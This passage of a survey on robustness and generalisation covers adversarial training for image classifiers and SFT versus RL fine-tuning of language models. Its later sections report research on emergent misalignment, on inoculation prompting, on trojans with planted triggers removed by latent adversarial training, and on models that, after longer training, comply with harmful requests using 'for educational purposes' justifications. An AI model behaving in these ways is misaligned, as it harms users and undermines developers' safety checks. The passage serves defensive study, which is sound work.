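Another safeguard is to keep training on old attacks. Each batch uses one known attack, and the method picks attacks more often when the network does badly on them. The table follows a CIFAR-10 network with both safeguards as it encounters four attacks in turn.

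| Latest attack added | $\ell_2$ | Spatial | $\ell_\infty$ | Recolouring | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |
| Spatial | 59.2% | 65.1% | 15.4% | 63.3% | 15.3% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 68.0% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 72.2% | 35.5% |
| Recolouring | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |

The network had most of its final robustness after training on only one of the four attacks. This was due to the penalty, since the same initial training without it scored 1.2% against all four. Training on the spatial attack then halved the combined score, because the network became less resistant to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Updating a model against one new attack can therefore make it more vulnerable to another that nobody has discovered yet.

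The next table compares the final network with networks trained on all four attacks from the start.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | All four together | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 84.3% | 37.4% | 61.1 |
| Average | 87.8% | 30.4% | 51.6 |
| One random attack per batch | 86.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 |
| Continual, with the penalty | 87.6% | 34.9% | 26.9 |

Continual training came within three points of the best result in less than half the time, and each update took about three hours. Training from scratch was more robust on CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet, though.

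Neither approach comes close to general robustness. Against the twelve attacks in the first table, the penalty raised the $\ell_2$ network's combined accuracy from 0.1% to 5.9%. Penalising the effect of random noise takes less compute and gave 6.2%, but it often reduced robustness when used during later fine-tuning.

### Choosing a pretrained network

Developers with little data usually start from a pretrained network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 such networks, using two adversarial losses and three ways of fine-tuning on six small datasets, for a total of 1,440 configurations. Each was trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and tested on unaltered images, $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, and common corruptions.

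The best network was a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, with about 90 million parameters. It was pretrained with supervision on the 22,000 classes of the larger ImageNet and used the TRADES form of adversarial training. Its accuracy averaged 66% over all datasets and tests. A hybrid of convolution and attention came second, and hybrids also did best among small networks. A ConvNeXt pretrained on captioned images ranked fourth. Pure attention networks did less well, though the study included none with more than 90 million parameters.

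These results came from updating the whole network for 50 passes through the data. The best averages were about 41% with only five passes and about 43% with training limited to the last layer, and networks with adversarial pretraining took the top three places. For natural shifts, by contrast, the advice is to fine-tune lightly. The difference is likely because ordinary pretrained features have little resistance to attacks, so fine-tuning has to change them, whereas adversarial pretraining already makes much of that change.

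Configurations that did well in one test usually did well in the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8. But two of the five tests used kinds of input the networks had been trained on, unaltered pictures and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. None of the tests used the spatial attack, which did the most damage in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

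## Do the same lessons hold for language models?

Large language models train on so much text that few subjects are entirely new to them, so "out of distribution" usually means different from the fine-tuning data, such as a new rule, task or situation. For example, a model might learn a card game during fine-tuning in which jacks count as 10, then receive a prompt in which they count as 11.

Developers fine-tune language models in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is ordinary training applied to text. The model learns to reproduce an example answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by minimising

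$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. A common version, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are right and earn a reward of 1, each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns almost nothing from that prompt.

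### Changed rules in a card game and on a map

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images. In one task, a card game, the model must combine the numbers on four cards into an expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model follows instructions to navigate city streets, using compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always states the current rule.

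The researchers trained all models with some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The scores for relative directions count single steps.

| Change in the test | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Relative directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
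| Relative directions, pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Cities worldwide instead of New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL improved every score, while further SFT lowered them all. But RL gained only three or four points on the new card values, where the model still failed most of the time. RL also relied on a checker that gave feedback on each attempt and let the model try again. Accuracy under the new card rule rose by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 points with one. RL failed when the model had no SFT beforehand, and it could not repair a model that had already had too much SFT.

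SFT is ordinary training, so these results seem to count against the third position, that careful ordinary training is enough. But later studies attribute much of the failure to how long the SFT lasted and which data it used.

### When to stop training

In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) reproduced the contrast and also measured accuracy under the changed rules throughout SFT. This accuracy peaked early and then fell, even as accuracy under the training rules kept rising. RL mostly restored the accuracy lost later in SFT and rarely beat the early peak. They saw the same pattern after training Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning. The model's average score on six other benchmarks fell from a peak of 55.3 to 51.1 by the end of SFT, and RL brought it back to 54.6.

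The loss on familiar data keeps falling after the peak, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop training. Image classifiers have the same problem. RL can help even if nobody knows where the peak was. But in the card game it worked only from checkpoints that solved roughly 40% to 80% of the familiar problems, probably because RL needs a mixture of right and wrong answers.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that longer training can improve generalisation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, mathematics scores had risen substantially, but some scores in other subjects had barely improved or had fallen. Over eight passes, many of these scores dipped and then rose above their starting level. Accuracy went from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science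 questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems.

The type of data explains part of the difference between the two studies. Long solutions include checking results and backtracking, which are useful in many subjects. Ren and colleagues found that training on long solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised the science score to 53.0%, while training on lower-quality mathematics solutions lowered it to 38.4%. But Jin and colleagues saw a decline even after training on reasoning data, so the choice of model may matter too. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, weaker models gained little from the same solutions and sometimes got worse. This favours the fifth position, that no method is general, since no single stopping rule suits every model and dataset.

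Longer training also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after writing a justification such as "for educational purposes".

### Better data for supervised fine-tuning

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) blame poor generalisation after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on prompts that never change. They trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, using prompts that named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the prompt gave the moves other names, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate fell from 98% to zero. The model could still solve the puzzles, as it succeeded 93% of the time when the researchers showed it the new names but scored the old ones as correct. It had learned to ignore the instruction naming the moves, which was the same in every training example.

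The remedy was to name the moves with random words in each example. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B. The hardest puzzles have a larger grid and two boxes.

| Training | Usual names | Numbers as names | Random symbols as names | Hardest puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT with varied names | 91% | 89% | 84% | 9% |
| SFT with worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 22% | 28% |
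| SFT with both | 100% | 98% | 100% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 55% | 10% |

This is strong evidence for the second position, wider training, because varying the names solved a problem caused by their lack of variety. It is weaker evidence that SFT is as good as RL, because Lin and colleagues chose the checkpoints by their average score on these same tests, and the worked reasoning came from a model that had already been trained with RL on the task.

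Difficult examples can also make SFT generalise badly. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) had the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer each training question eight times, and called a question hard if every answer was wrong. GRPO gives such questions no weight, whereas SFT trains on them like any others. SFT on hard ImageNet pictures raised accuracy on ImageNet from 78.3% to 85.3% but lowered it on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R from 57.3% to 43.3%. SFT on pictures of medium difficulty raised both, to 85.5% and 58.7%. Removing the hard examples before SFT gave better OOD results than RL. Mislabelled pictures would often count as hard, so part of the harm may come from memorising wrong labels.

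In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that comparisons of RL and SFT often give SFT less data. In their experiments, RL used eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while SFT initially used one correct solution. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve reasoning tasks outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on about 15,000 solutions did worse. SFT caught up when it had as many attempts as RL, about 138,000, even though about 98,000 of them ended in a wrong answer. It overtook RL when 90% of its data came from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model.

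Hou and colleagues think larger datasets helped because they contained more of the rare ways to solve a problem. Their result supports careful ordinary training on varied data. But the best data came mostly from a model trained with RL, so developers may still need RL to produce it.

### Reasoning about pictures

Worked reasoning might also help with the image benchmarks from earlier sections. In *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLMs for Domain Generalization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a chain of reasoning for each picture in four DomainBed datasets, without showing it the label. They then fine-tuned InternVL3-8B, a smaller model that accepts images, and tested it on held-out domains.

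| Fine-tuning | OfficeHome | Camera traps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 46.8% |
| Labels only | 89.4% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o's reasoning only | 88.8% | 64.6% |
| Labels and GPT-4o's reasoning | 90.6% | 67.2% |
| Labels and, in later rounds, the model's own reasoning | 91.7% | 70.7% |

Training on reasoning alone did slightly worse than training on labels alone. GPT-4o's descriptions of backgrounds and viewpoints were hard for the smaller model to reproduce, and learning to reproduce them left less of the training for predicting the label. In the last row, the model wrote its own reasoning, and the researchers fine-tuned it again on the chains that reached the correct label, for three rounds in all. Hou and colleagues similarly found that solutions from a closely related model worked better than those from a stronger one.

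The full method averaged 86.9% over the four datasets, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Ordinary training on labels accounted for most of the improvement, including 20 of the 24 points gained on the camera traps. The results therefore support broad pretraining followed by careful ordinary training, with a smaller contribution from reasoning. They do not show how many of the test pictures resembled the pretraining data.

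### Broad misbehaviour from narrow data

Fine-tuning can also generalise too far. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, try to prevent this by asking for the unwanted behaviour during training:

1. Write a short instruction that brings out the unwanted trait.
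2. Add it to the training prompts and leave the example answers unchanged.
3. Fine-tune as usual.
4. Remove the instruction when the model goes into use.

In one test, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When tested without that instruction, the model almost always answered in English but still often used capitals.

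Tan and colleagues argue that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Suppose the model gives the next Spanish word a probability of 0.01. The gradient that raises the word's score has size $1-0.01=0.99$. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the gradient shrinks to 0.05.

The single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. One of these datasets contained only harmless, unpopular tastes in art, music and literature.

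Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on a spurious feature. In their training set of restaurant reviews, every review that mentioned ambience had a high rating and every other review had a low one. The test set reversed the pattern. Instructing the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious feature. The training set had no examples that broke the pattern, which group DRO and last-layer retraining need. But someone still has to identify the feature, since instructions that named a different one worked much worse. Small changes in wording could also matter. In a test on agreeing with users' mistakes, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one instruction far less effective.

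*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that the misbehaviour can return when a prompt resembles the training data, even after inoculation, mixing in harmless data or later training on harmless data. Tests without such prompts would miss it. Adding written reasoning to the training data lowered misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1% when the researchers restored the exact instruction.

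Other studies found the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved inoculation earlier in training, but every cue that resembled the training prompt still increased misalignment. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the behaviour returned more strongly when a prompt produced internal activity more like that from the inoculation prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) proposes further training in which the model sees the inoculation prompt but learns to answer as it would without it.

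These results suggest that the model learns different behaviour for different contexts, much like Zhu and colleagues' models that receive domain information. Inoculation is still useful if the context never recurs. *Conditional misalignment* cites a 75% to 90% reduction in misalignment in Anthropic's production RL, measured without the inoculation prompt.

Inoculation did less well in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), reducing misalignment only modestly in a 7-billion-parameter model. A KL penalty, which limits how far the model's outputs drift during fine-tuning, cut misalignment by about 95%. This favours the fourth position, broad pretraining and light fine-tuning, but the study's preferred remedy was to mix in carefully selected safety examples, which also let the model learn its intended task. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent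 Misalignment* (2026) likewise found that mixing in the model's reports about itself worked better than inoculation for GPT-4.1 on the unpopular-tastes data, though this can increase the number of training examples by 50%.

### Changing internal activity during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, acts on the network itself instead of the prompt. Tan and colleagues list it among the methods that intervene on a model's activations during training. It has three steps:

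1. Find a direction $v$, of length 1, in the model's internal activity that represents the unwanted concept.
2. During fine-tuning, remove the part of the activity $h$ that lies along this direction.
3. Test the model on new inputs, where relying on the concept would lead to wrong answers or misbehaviour.

The second step replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

For example, if $h=(2,\,1)$ and $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$, then $h\cdot v=2$ and $h'=(0.8,\,-0.6)$, which has no component along $v$. If $v$ represented ambience in the restaurant reviews, the model could no longer use that direction to predict ratings during fine-tuning and would have to rely on something else, such as comments about the food. It could still use ambience if another direction also encoded it.

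The aim is close to that of invariance methods, but here a person decides what to remove. Inoculation needs similar knowledge but only changes the prompts, so it also works when the developer cannot access the model's internals. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* tested a related method that steers internal activity along a direction computed in advance for an unwanted trait. Steering reduced misalignment by about 95%, as did the KL penalty. This supports intervening on internal activity, although steering differs from ablation.

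Latent adversarial training is for failures that nobody has identified. A model might contain a trojan, which is harmful behaviour that only a planted trigger sets off. Ordinary adversarial training changes inputs and may never find the trigger. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, change the network's internal activity instead. If $g_\theta$ stands for the earlier layers and $f_\theta$ for the later ones, the objective is

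$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(g_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

The change $\delta$ might switch on the harmful behaviour directly, and training then teaches the later layers to give the correct output anyway. Casper and colleagues used the method to remove trojans and defend against types of attack they had left out of training.

This is worst-case training, the second position, with a set of changes that does not depend on a list of inputs. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version that directs the changes at particular harmful behaviours. It is somewhat less general, because someone must first specify the behaviour. Both versions assume that a limited change in internal activity can imitate the effect of a real trigger, and developers cannot check this for a trigger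 they have not found.
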